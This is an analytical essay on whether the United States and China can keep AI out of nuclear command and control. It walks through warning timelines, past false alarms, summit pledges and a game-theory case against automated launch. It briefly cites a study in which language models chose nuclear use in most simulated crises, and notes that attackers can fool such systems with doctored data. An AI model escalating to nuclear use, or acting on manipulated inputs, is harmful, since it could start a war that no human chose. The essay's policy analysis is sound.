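# US-China cooperation on keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, and what it suggests for other AI agreements

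## What is nuclear command and control, and where could AI enter it?

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures, sensors and networks through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders to its forces. In November 2024, after a meeting in Lima, the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (the Lima statement). Can two rivals agree to keep artificial intelligence out of their NC3, and why would they stick to the agreement? One possible reason is that neither has much to gain by breaking it, openly or in secret.

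The strength of that reason depends on where in the system AI would be used. NC3 involves many linked tasks, and a computer that schedules missile repairs is very different from one that launches missiles.

The United States has published more about its NC3 than any other nuclear power, so most of what outsiders know concerns the American system. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft, phone lines and undersea cables. Successive governments added these piece by piece from the 1950s on, without an overall design. The military holds the system to an "always/never" requirement: forces must always be able to carry out a launch order from the president, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. These demands conflict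 because making it easier for a valid order to get through also leaves fewer safeguards against a mistaken one.

### One warning, from sensor to launch

Most public timelines describe a hypothetical Russian attack on the United States with long-range missiles. American satellites would detect the launch first, using infrared sensors that pick up the heat of a missile's exhaust. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, puts detection at about one minute after launch. The engines burn for four to seven minutes. The missile then coasts, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain have to track it.

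The radars also serve as a check. The American warning system uses two independent kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls this "dual phenomenology". Sunlight can cause a false reading in an infrared sensor but is very unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same moment.

Next, people have to work out what the sensors have picked up. The best public description of this stage, though its details may be out of date, comes from a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. Hayes (2026) obtained the instruction and analyzed it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Operators first separate a real event from noise such as an aurora or solar glare. Then they judge from its position and direction whether it threatens anyone they have to protect, and pass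 the result to the command centers. They can adjust the rate of false reports, but Strategic Command accepts in the instruction that they can never reduce it to zero.

The tolerable number of false reports depends on what is under threat. For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, commanders have accepted more mistakes in exchange for speed. For an attack on North America, they demand "unambiguous" warning, a standard Hayes thinks is close to delusional because information in a crisis is usually bad. People still do much of the work by hand. In the regional warning system, operators read reports over voice lines in a fixed format, and in peacetime they must take two separate actions to release a warning message. A site commander may drop the second action in a crisis, when a mistake would do the most harm.

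NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches North American airspace, holds a series of increasingly serious conferences to assess whether the continent is under attack. Most events don't get past the early ones. In figures that Hayes reproduces from a 1985 thesis, only six reached a "threat assessment conference". If a warning passed these stages, the president would join an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and other advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command and control.

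In the United States, only the president has launch authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. Advisers can counsel the president but have no vote. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper and finds that it rests largely on policy tradition. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a disarmament specialist at Princeton, estimated in The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have at most ten minutes to decide whether to fire the land-based missiles.

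The order then goes out as an emergency action message, a short coded text. It can come from the Pentagon, from Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska, or from an aircraft if the ground sites have been destroyed. Crews in launch centers, submarines and bombers check that the codes are genuine before they act. According to a 1975 report by the research organisation RAND, published by the National Security Archive (2019), missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Nobody can recall the missiles once they are launched. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear risks, estimates that the first impacts would come about thirty minutes after the Russian launch.

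These figures come from different authors and decades, so the sum is rough. Launching takes about seven of the thirty minutes and the decision at most ten. That leaves about thirteen minutes to detect the missiles, assess the warning and reach the president. Part of that time is spent waiting for the missiles to climb into radar view, because the radars cannot confirm anything before then. Missiles from a submarine near the coast would arrive sooner. Neighbouring nuclear states have even less time. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said that in May 2025 the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

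### Why anyone would launch before impact

Much of the American haste comes from keeping missiles in fixed silos. An attacker knows where the silos are and can target them, so a government that wants to use those missiles may have to fire them before the enemy's arrive. Launch on warning means launching after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. The United States keeps this option open, and its officials tend to call it "launch under attack", a term Su and colleagues find misleading because the American missiles would leave before any enemy warhead had exploded.

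A state with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, has less reason to launch quickly. Submarines provide much of this capability because they are hard to find and destroy. A president who trusts the submarines can wait and still retaliate even if the silos are destroyed. Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that a country that gave up its silo-based missiles would no longer have to launch them on a warning, which would make a false warning less dangerous, whatever software produced it. The risk of putting AI into a warning system therefore depends heavily on which missiles the system is meant to protect.

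China's practice is much harder to describe. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. According to Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, its top civilian and military leaders hold authority over nuclear use. They also mention a closed network for missile brigades, called "automated command and control", that helps commanders gather intelligence. The name predates the current interest in AI, so it is weak evidence that the network uses any. Su and colleagues describe a growing set of early-warning satellites and radars, whose data probably flows to joint command posts.

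American officials say that China may be moving towards launch on warning, and point to its new silos. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of the Chinese missile force, has claimed that the force can react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before the enemy's weapons land. His claim fits the American suspicion, but he is only one source, and outsiders have little to check it against. Published sources do not establish how many Chinese leaders would have to agree to a launch, or how long they would have to decide.

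### The possible uses of AI

Computers are already used throughout this chain, and AI could in principle replace any of them. Lin arranges the possible uses between two extremes. At the mundane end, a word processor completes sentences in a report written by nuclear staff. Predictive maintenance is a step up, with software estimating which part of a missile is about to fail so that a crew can replace it first. Planners could also use AI long before any crisis, for instance to choose a cruise missile's flight path. People have time to check the output in such cases, and a mistake would usually cost money or make a plan less effective.

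Closer to the warning, there is little time. AI could combine data from many sensors and judge whether they indicate an attack, or it could suggest responses to commanders. Wehsener and colleagues add targeting, where software could help re-aim weapons quickly if the enemy's forces moved. All of these are decision support, in which AI filters data, assesses warnings or proposes options while a human decides. The human may not decide very independently, because people tend to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants (automation bias). After the decision, AI could also speed up the transmission of the order.

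The far end of the range is an automated launch system, which can launch nuclear weapons without a further human decision once it is switched on. The Soviet Perimeter system, which Russia reportedly still maintains, is the closest known system to this. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision and calls using AI for it absurd on its face. The uses that governments might want are in the middle of the range.

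What counts as AI also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that works on nuclear communications, says AI has been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades, which is true in an older sense of the term. SAGE, an American air-defense network of the late 1950s, linked warning and command centers through one of the first computer networks. Systems of that kind follow rules written by programmers, such as one that raises an alarm when a heat source reaches a certain brightness and moves in a certain way. When the alarm is wrong, an engineer can, at least in principle, trace the error to the faulty rule.

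In machine learning, by contrast, developers give the software a large set of examples, and a training procedure adjusts its many internal values until the outputs fit. Any rules the system has learned are held in those values, and Lin explains that people generally cannot read them there. An officer with only a few minutes to decide would therefore have trouble finding out why the system had raised an alarm. Suitable examples are also scarce. Su and colleagues point out that there have been very few nuclear crises to train on and no nuclear missile attacks. Developers would have to invent much of the data, and the system could become very good at recognising the kinds of attack they had imagined but still miss others.

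Two people can thus disagree about whether AI is already in NC3 while describing the same computers. As Lin says, what any particular state does with machine learning there is not publicly known. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's joint AI center, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to build AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. This seems to conflict with testimony he quotes in the same article. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command will use AI and machine learning to speed up decision-making, with humans keeping authority over it. Shanahan and Cotton may both be right if using AI in this way doesn't count as building it "directly" into NC3.

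Shanahan worries more about indirect routes. Suppose an intelligence analyst uses a language model to summarise reports on an enemy's troop movements. The summary goes into a briefing, the briefing influences what the president believes about the enemy's intentions, and a warning arrives the next morning. Nobody has put AI into NC3, and the president may not know that a model was involved. The Pentagon is also bringing AI and NC3 closer together. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the Pentagon's strategy for linking command networks across the armed services. The strategy relies on AI to sort and analyse incoming information, and one of its five lines of effort is to integrate NC3.

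### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a training tape ended up in a live American warning computer. Screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Meanwhile, officers contacted the radar stations and checked the satellite data directly. Neither source showed any missiles, and after about eight minutes NORAD judged the alarm false.

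Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack. A realistic exercise tape reproduces what the sensors would report in a war, so only somebody able to look beyond the data could have spotted the error. This seems a little too strong. The officers in 1979 checked the sensors directly, bypassing the computer that held the tape, and an AI with its own connection to the radars might have found the same mismatch. An AI that received only the tape's data could not have found it, and might well have reported the attack with great confidence. Whether a military gives its AI direct access to the radars depends on wiring and budgets as much as on the AI itself.

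The Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, when Oko, a partly automated satellite warning system, reported one American missile and then four more. Su and colleagues attribute the alarm to a malfunction, and the usual explanation is that the sensors registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he told them it was false. By his later account, he was far from certain, but five missiles made little sense as the opening of a nuclear war, the ground radars had confirmed nothing, and he did not much trust such a new system.

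The first of those reasons came not from a sensor but from Petrov's idea of how a war would start, which the warning did not fit. A programmer could write that idea as a rule, but somebody would have to think of it beforehand, and the rule would fail against an enemy who did begin with five missiles.

Neither Petrov nor the officers who checked the radars in 1979 had launch authority. They worked at the warning stage. A government could automate their jobs and still leave the decision to launch with its leader.

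## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

The Lima statement's one sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them, so it would allow a government to use AI in the steps leading up to that decision. The United States had made a broader promise on its own two years earlier, and China has not publicly matched it.

### Pledges before Lima

The American promise is in the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, which set out the Biden administration's nuclear policy. The administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. A missile warning informs that decision, so on a natural reading the promise covers the officers at NORAD as well as the president. It doesn't specify what the human in the loop has to do, so an officer who clicks "confirm" on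 whatever the computer reports meets the requirement as well as one who spends two minutes checking the radar data.

Britain had promised in a June 2022 policy paper on military AI to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. That phrase is narrower, since "political control" suggests the prime minister more than the staff who handle warnings of an attack. Later that summer, Britain, France and the United States adopted the fuller wording, including "informing", in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. None of these texts is law, and a posture review applies only until an administration writes a new one.

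The United States then tried to get China to make the same promise. Before Biden met Xi near San Francisco in November 2023, newspapers reported that the two might announce a limit on AI in nuclear command, but the leaders announced only that their officials would talk about AI. The officials met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. That month Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the allied pledge, but neither accepted.

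In September 2024, about sixty governments, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI at a summit in Seoul. China sent a delegation but did not endorse this document either, though it had supported the milder text of the first such summit, held in The Hague in 2023. At that point, China's record gave little reason to expect an agreement in November.

### One sentence from Lima

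Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Peru. According to the White House's readout, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it prudently and responsibly. The Chinese foreign ministry's account contains the same commitment in nearly the same words. Each government writes its own readout of such meetings and tends to leave out what it conceded, so the two accounts often differ. The match is therefore better evidence of a real agreement than either text alone.

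However, neither government signed the commitment. It appears only in readouts, which are governments' public accounts of a meeting, and no court or treaty body can enforce them. Trump could have dropped the commitment in January 2025 without telling anyone. As far as the public record shows, he has neither renounced it nor repeated it in the same words.

The statement also has no definitions, which makes it hard to apply even to the case it seems to fit best. Suppose a leader who fears a strike on the capital switches on an automated launch system during a crisis. Two hours later the leader is dead and the system launches the missiles. Most people would call this a machine's decision, but the government could reply that a human made it by switching the system on. The Lima statement doesn't rule out that reply, because it doesn't specify when the decision takes place.

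A more ordinary problem is that a human can make the decision while relying on AI for warning and advice. Software could classify radar returns as an attack with 97 percent confidence and rank three possible responses. If the president has six minutes left and picks the first, a human has made the decision, so the United States has kept the commitment it made in Lima, even if no officer looked at the radar data. The American wording of 2022 would at least let people ask whether a human had any part in producing the warning.

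The statement has no provision for verification, or collecting evidence on whether the other side complies. It binds only two of the nine nuclear-armed states. The two do not include Russia, whose forces the American warning system was largely built to watch. However, a Chinese president did agree to a limit that his government had declined to endorse in other settings. The statement did not require either side to give up anything it was known to want, which may be why they could agree to it.

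### Congress, the United Nations and the 2026 summit

American law on the subject is only slightly firmer. In the annual defense policy act that Biden signed in December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Because this is a statute, a new president cannot replace it with another policy paper. But it is a statement of policy with no penalty attached, and the quoted phrase concerns what happens after the president has decided.

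In 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced a stricter bill that would have barred federal spending on any system that launches nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it as a separate law. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human responsibility and judgment as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither had passed by late November (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

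The two governments have agreed on less in international forums. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. More than a hundred states voted for it, and the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. The American vote seems odd given the American pledge. One possible explanation is that a government can accept a rule for itself but still object when states without nuclear weapons try to write it.

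The third summit on military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, went worse than the one in Seoul. Only 35 of the 85 countries present supported its declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. Two years earlier, the United States had been asking other countries to sign such declarations. The Trump administration is suspicious of international rules on AI in general, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes the president's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of it. Any further agreement would therefore have to come from the two leaders and their officials.

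### From Busan to Washington

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, mainly to settle a truce in their trade war. The Chinese account of the meeting listed AI as a promising field for cooperation, along with telecom fraud and infectious diseases. Nuclear command did not appear in the published results. Shortly before the meeting, Trump had announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons again.

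The two met again in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to describe their relations as a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that in November the Chinese foreign ministry promised an action plan for this relationship but gave no details or timetable.

The September summit in Washington produced a more definite agreement. The presidents agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for each government to tell the other about serious AI incidents. Such a channel is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had prepared the summit in talks that covered both trade and AI, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*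 (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also describes the AI exchange as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

The two governments described the talks differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, though most researchers use the word for systems far more capable than people. The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Three days after the announcement, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as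 pathway for global governance* also quotes him as wanting the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which is close to the opposite of what Trump wants.

The disagreement over the name is probably harmless, but the choice of subjects shows how far the dialogue is from nuclear command. Bessent suggested that future rounds could deal with AI agents that nobody can control and with the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. On 10 November he added that the two sides would compare how they test new models before launch and how they keep human judgment "firmly in command", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. In these cases the danger comes from a third party or from the software itself. None of these subjects would require either government to discuss its own nuclear forces, and a treasury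 secretary and a vice premier for the economy do not run those forces.

Public reports do not establish whether the November round took place or, if it did, what the teams concluded. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in a Taiwanese newspaper, gave the date as 27 November and described preparations within the two countries' trade consultations. On 24 November, a caption to Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the talks as due that month. The article, an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The American side treated the November meeting as the first of the series, while UDN counted the September talks as the first.

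### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. If he described the agreement accurately, it covers much more than the sentence from Lima.

It is hard to know how much more the new formula covers than the old one. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first applied the rule to "any military decisions" and then, in the same sentence, to "major military actions". A drone's selection of a truck to attack is a military decision, but hardly a major military action. Later he said that no major operation should begin "without a human being involved". All three versions would cover a nuclear launch. But being involved in a decision is less than controlling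 it, so the new formula, though wider than the old one, may be weaker.

VOA points out that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails" on AI, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said both countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control.

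Xi's words sound like Bessent's but may refer to something else. They could mean losing control of a model that behaves in ways its developers cannot stop, which can happen in a civilian laboratory with no weapon involved. They could also mean a military handing a decision to software that works as intended. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether, on the American side, a commander could satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has answered that question or explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

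The 2026 Shenzhen understanding has a weaker basis than the 2024 Lima statement. Both governments published the same commitment in 2024, but in 2026 one American official described a commitment on television and China published a more general sentence compatible with it.

Vladimir Putin joined the two presidents later the same day, in the first meeting of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. Xinhua published their joint text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which has four points. In the last, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI, although this last point would have been the obvious place to bring Russia into the Lima statement.

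The promised dialogue has no timetable either, and Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy". A dialogue on nuclear risks could take up AI, and would be a more natural place to discuss it than talks led by finance officials. Whether that happens depends largely on Beijing, which has avoided nearly all nuclear negotiations.

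### Why China holds back

China's oldest objection is that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Those two countries each have several thousand warheads, while the Pentagon expects China to reach about 1,000 by the end of the decade (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026, and Washington wants China to join whatever replaces it. Beijing refuses to join three-way reduction talks because of the gap in numbers, and holds that the states with the most weapons should cut first.

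Strictly speaking, the objection doesn't apply to AI, because a state with 600 warheads and a state with 4,000 can both promise that humans will decide on launch without changing the ratio between them. But a more detailed agreement would require officials to describe how warnings reach the leadership and who acts on them. The weaker side has more to lose from this, since a smaller force depends more on the enemy not knowing where it is and how it works. Beijing may also suspect that a first nuclear negotiation would make it harder to refuse a later one about warheads. These are inferences from China's general attitude, since it has published little about its reasons on AI in particular.

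A further reason is China's policy of no first use, which it has declared since its first nuclear test in 1964. In 2024 it proposed a no-first-use treaty among the five nuclear states recognized in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first, so from Beijing's point of view the Americans are asking for rules on software while refusing the rule that would matter most. Xi went further in Shenzhen and said that nuclear weapons should be completely banned and destroyed, according to HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China*, which took his remarks from Chinese state media via the BBC. This call is hard to reconcile with the new silos, but it lets Chinese diplomats present narrower proposals as a distraction.

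No first use would also seem to make an AI rule less necessary for China, but only if China waits for the first warheads to land before it retaliates. If it is moving towards launch on warning, as American officials suspect, its commanders could mistake a false alarm for an attack and fire first, believing that they were retaliating as the policy allows.

American and Chinese officials held a rare round of nuclear arms-control talks in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its territory. At Shenzhen, Xi again urged Washington to do the right thing on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. Wu Xinbo, a dean at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that the Taiwan question bears directly on "strategic stability" between the two countries. American specialists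 usually use this phrase to mean that neither side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons. Wu uses it to cover the whole political relationship, so in his sense an American shipment of missiles to Taipei can upset strategic stability.

This gives Beijing a reason to treat nuclear talks as a favour it can withdraw. An agreement that depended on yearly meetings of experts would be at risk every time the United States sold arms to Taiwan. But Xi agreed to the Lima statement only four months after his government suspended the talks. The dispute over Taiwan evidently did not prevent the two leaders from agreeing on a single sentence, perhaps because it required no further meetings.

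### Why the United States holds back

American critics of an agreement fear that a written limit would slow the US military while China's military ignored it. Congress controls the Pentagon's budget, reporters cover the Pentagon, and its contractors publish a good deal, so a broken American promise would have a fair chance of becoming public. The critics expect no such exposure in China.

The worry about Chinese intentions has some basis. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Critics can also point out that the summits have brought Washington little. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, thinks Beijing's aim was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". If he is right, a dialogue about AI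 would suit China even if it never led to a rule.

The Trump administration sees AI as a race with one winner, so it sees nearly any limit as a concession. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After Shenzhen he was open to "moderate regulations", but he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had meanwhile announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and AI.

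Bessent thinks the United States must stay ahead in AI, but he argued on CNBC that the human-involvement rule had "nothing to do with competition". The distinction is sensible, because a promise to keep a person in the decision to launch gives up very few of the military benefits of a better model. American labs can keep building, and Washington can keep restricting chip exports, as it did with a new rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

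Those who favour talks also reply that the United States bound itself in 2022 without asking for anything in return. If American forces are going to keep humans in control anyway, a Chinese promise to do the same is a gain even if American officials only half believe it. At worst, China cheats and the United States is where it would have been without the agreement. This argument seems right for the decision to launch, but it is less convincing for warning and advice, because Strategic Command plans to use AI there and a strict rule would take away something the military wants.

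Liao still sees a point in talks despite China's ambitions. He wants the two governments to define which decisions humans must make, because commanders under wartime pressure may otherwise come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also admits that specialists have few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war, and wants them to develop some "before paying a terrible price". This criticism of both sides is fair, because negotiators cannot easily write a rule against a failure that nobody has described.

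The two militaries have their own channels, which might suit the subject better than the economic one. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and one on unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The militaries are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing made public after the September summit. Progress has been slow, reportedly because of disagreement within the American administration.

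## Why would either side gain little by letting AI decide on launch?

An agreement that nobody can enforce lasts only if each side would rather keep it than break it. This seems likely for launch authority, and simple game theory helps show why and where the argument could fail. Here, a state defects if it builds and switches on an automated launch system, openly or in secret. A state that lets software sort its radar data but leaves the launch order to its leader still counts as restrained.

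With two states and two choices there are four outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the customary letters for what one player gets in each:

- R (reward): both sides restrain.
- T (temptation): this side defects and the other restrains.
- P (punishment): both defect.
- S (the "sucker" payoff): this side restrains and the other defects.

A country's gain from defection is T − R, how much better off it is if it cheats while the other complies than if both comply. Its exposure is R − S, how much it loses if it complies and the other cheats. Whether China cheats depends on China's gain, which may be small or negative even where American exposure is large. American critics who fear that China will cheat are usually thinking of American exposure.

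### Certain retaliation against accidental war

An automated launch system has one obvious military benefit. If an attack kills the leaders or cuts them off from their forces, the missiles still fly. Let b be the yearly value of this more certain retaliation. The obvious cost is that the system might launch when nobody has attacked. Let a be the added chance of such an accident in a year, and L the loss from the nuclear war that follows. Then:

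T − R = b − a × L

Suppose, for illustration, that b = 10, a = 1 in 10,000 and L = 1,000,000, with b and L in arbitrary units. The expected loss from accidents is then 100 a year, so the gain from defection is 10 − 100 = −90. A government in this position loses by defecting even if its rival never finds out. With b and L unchanged, defection brings a gain only if a is below 1 in 100,000, the point at which the expected loss equals the benefit of 10.

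A military would struggle to show that its system was that safe. By a common statistical rule of thumb, after n years of operation without an accident, engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly accident rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 years without an accident. Simulations would be faster, but they would help only if they resembled a real nuclear crisis, and there is hardly any data to check them against. Ordinary military software can fail in ways its makers did not foresee. In 2007, for example, a software fault cut off navigation and some communications on eight F-22 fighters when they crossed the international date line (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019).

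The same ignorance weakens the argument for restraint, because nobody can show that a is as high as 1 in 10,000. A general who trusted the engineers and put a at 1 in a million would calculate a gain of 9. The argument therefore holds only if leaders are cautious about a number they cannot measure.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. This gives little reason to expect a low yearly accident rate, though it doesn't measure that rate, since real crises are rare and nobody proposes connecting a chatbot to a missile. Outsiders can also fool machine-learning systems by feeding them doctored data. A nuclear rival would mostly want to stop the system from launching, which would lower b, while a terrorist group might want to trigger a launch,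 which would raise a.

People make mistakes too, so automation could plausibly reduce accidents in warning systems, but this is much less plausible for launch decisions. Leaders are unlikely to give up the power to order a launch themselves, so a machine that could also launch would add a second way for a nuclear war to start without removing the first. It could lower the total risk only by making leaders less hasty, which was reportedly the purpose of the Soviet Perimeter system.

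### Why b is small for a state that can already retaliate

Retaliation brings nobody back to life. Its value to a government lies mostly in discouraging the attack, so b can be written as d × L, where d is the amount by which the system lowers the yearly chance of a deliberate nuclear attack. (This assumes that a deliberate war and an accidental one would be equally bad.) The gain from defection then becomes:

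T − R = (d − a) × L

In the example, d is 1 in 100,000. L now multiplies both terms, so it can no longer change the sign. The sign depends on whether the machine would prevent more wars than it started. A more terrible war would make it worse for the machine to start one, but would also make it more valuable to prevent an attack, so the common argument that nuclear war is too terrible to leave to a machine doesn't settle the question.

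For a state with a secure second strike, d is tiny. An enemy planning to attack the United States already has to expect retaliation from American submarines. Raising the chance of retaliation from, say, 97 to 99 percent would deter only an enemy willing to attack at 97. Horowitz and colleagues therefore expect states that feel secure to see little advantage in automation, and states that doubt their forces would survive to accept more risk. China is less secure than the United States, with about 600 warheads against 3,700 by AI Frontiers' count. But according to the commentary, China's deterrent has worked at that size, which suggests that b is modest for China too, though probably larger than for the United States.

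Speed adds less in a nuclear war than in a conventional one, where AI helps forces find moving targets, hit them and check the damage thousands of times over. Nuclear targets are mostly large, and planners choose them in advance.

An automated launch system also deters only an enemy who knows about it. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation is in software, which a state can't easily show to others. They compare it to a game of chicken in which a driver tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window for the other driver to see. A state that automated in secret would therefore bear the full risk of an accident and get little deterrence. Announcing the system might deter more, but it would end the agreement and let the rival respond. Secret cheating, the most tempting kind under most arms agreements, makes little sense here unless the state wants the system to reassure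 its own leaders.

### Who pays for an accident

A country that broke an agreement by letting AI decide on launch would itself bear the risk of an accident. If a Chinese system fired at the United States by mistake, American missiles would probably land in China within the hour. Under many other agreements, the cheater takes the benefit and leaves the others with the damage. For example, a country that exceeds its fishing quota sells the extra fish, while everybody's stocks shrink.

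Its rival would bear it as well. With the same a and L, a state that kept AI out of launch decisions while its rival automated them would lose 100 a year on average and get nothing in return. Each state is therefore considerably exposed to the other's choice, even though a state that defected would also leave itself worse off. This gives each government a selfish reason to want the other's weapons under firm control. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) offers a Cold War precedent. To protect itself, the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization.

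### Would leaders give up the decision?

The analysis so far has treated each state as a single rational actor, but in practice leaders decide, and they have their own reasons to keep launch authority. Ford (2026), a former American arms-control official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that if there is any power leaders would refuse to hand to a computer, it is presumably this one. A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that politicians would not let software pick a Supreme Court justice, so they are unlikely to let it start a nuclear war. An elected leader would also have to defend the idea in public, and the commentary reports that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time".

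Even a dictator, whom no voters or courts can stop, has reason not to let AI decide on launch, because his position depends on nobody else being able to act alone. AI Frontiers cites China's "Chairman Responsibility System", under which only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, currently Xi, can order a nuclear launch, though most published accounts of Chinese practice are less definite. A machine that could launch without Xi would weaken his monopoly and give some power to the engineers who maintained it and the officers who could switch it on.

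Horowitz and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a regime that feared a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could run them without the rest of the military. This incentive is real, but it is mostly a reason to automate the steps after the leader's order. A ruler who distrusts the generals wants launch orders carried out, and that doesn't require letting AI decide whether to launch.

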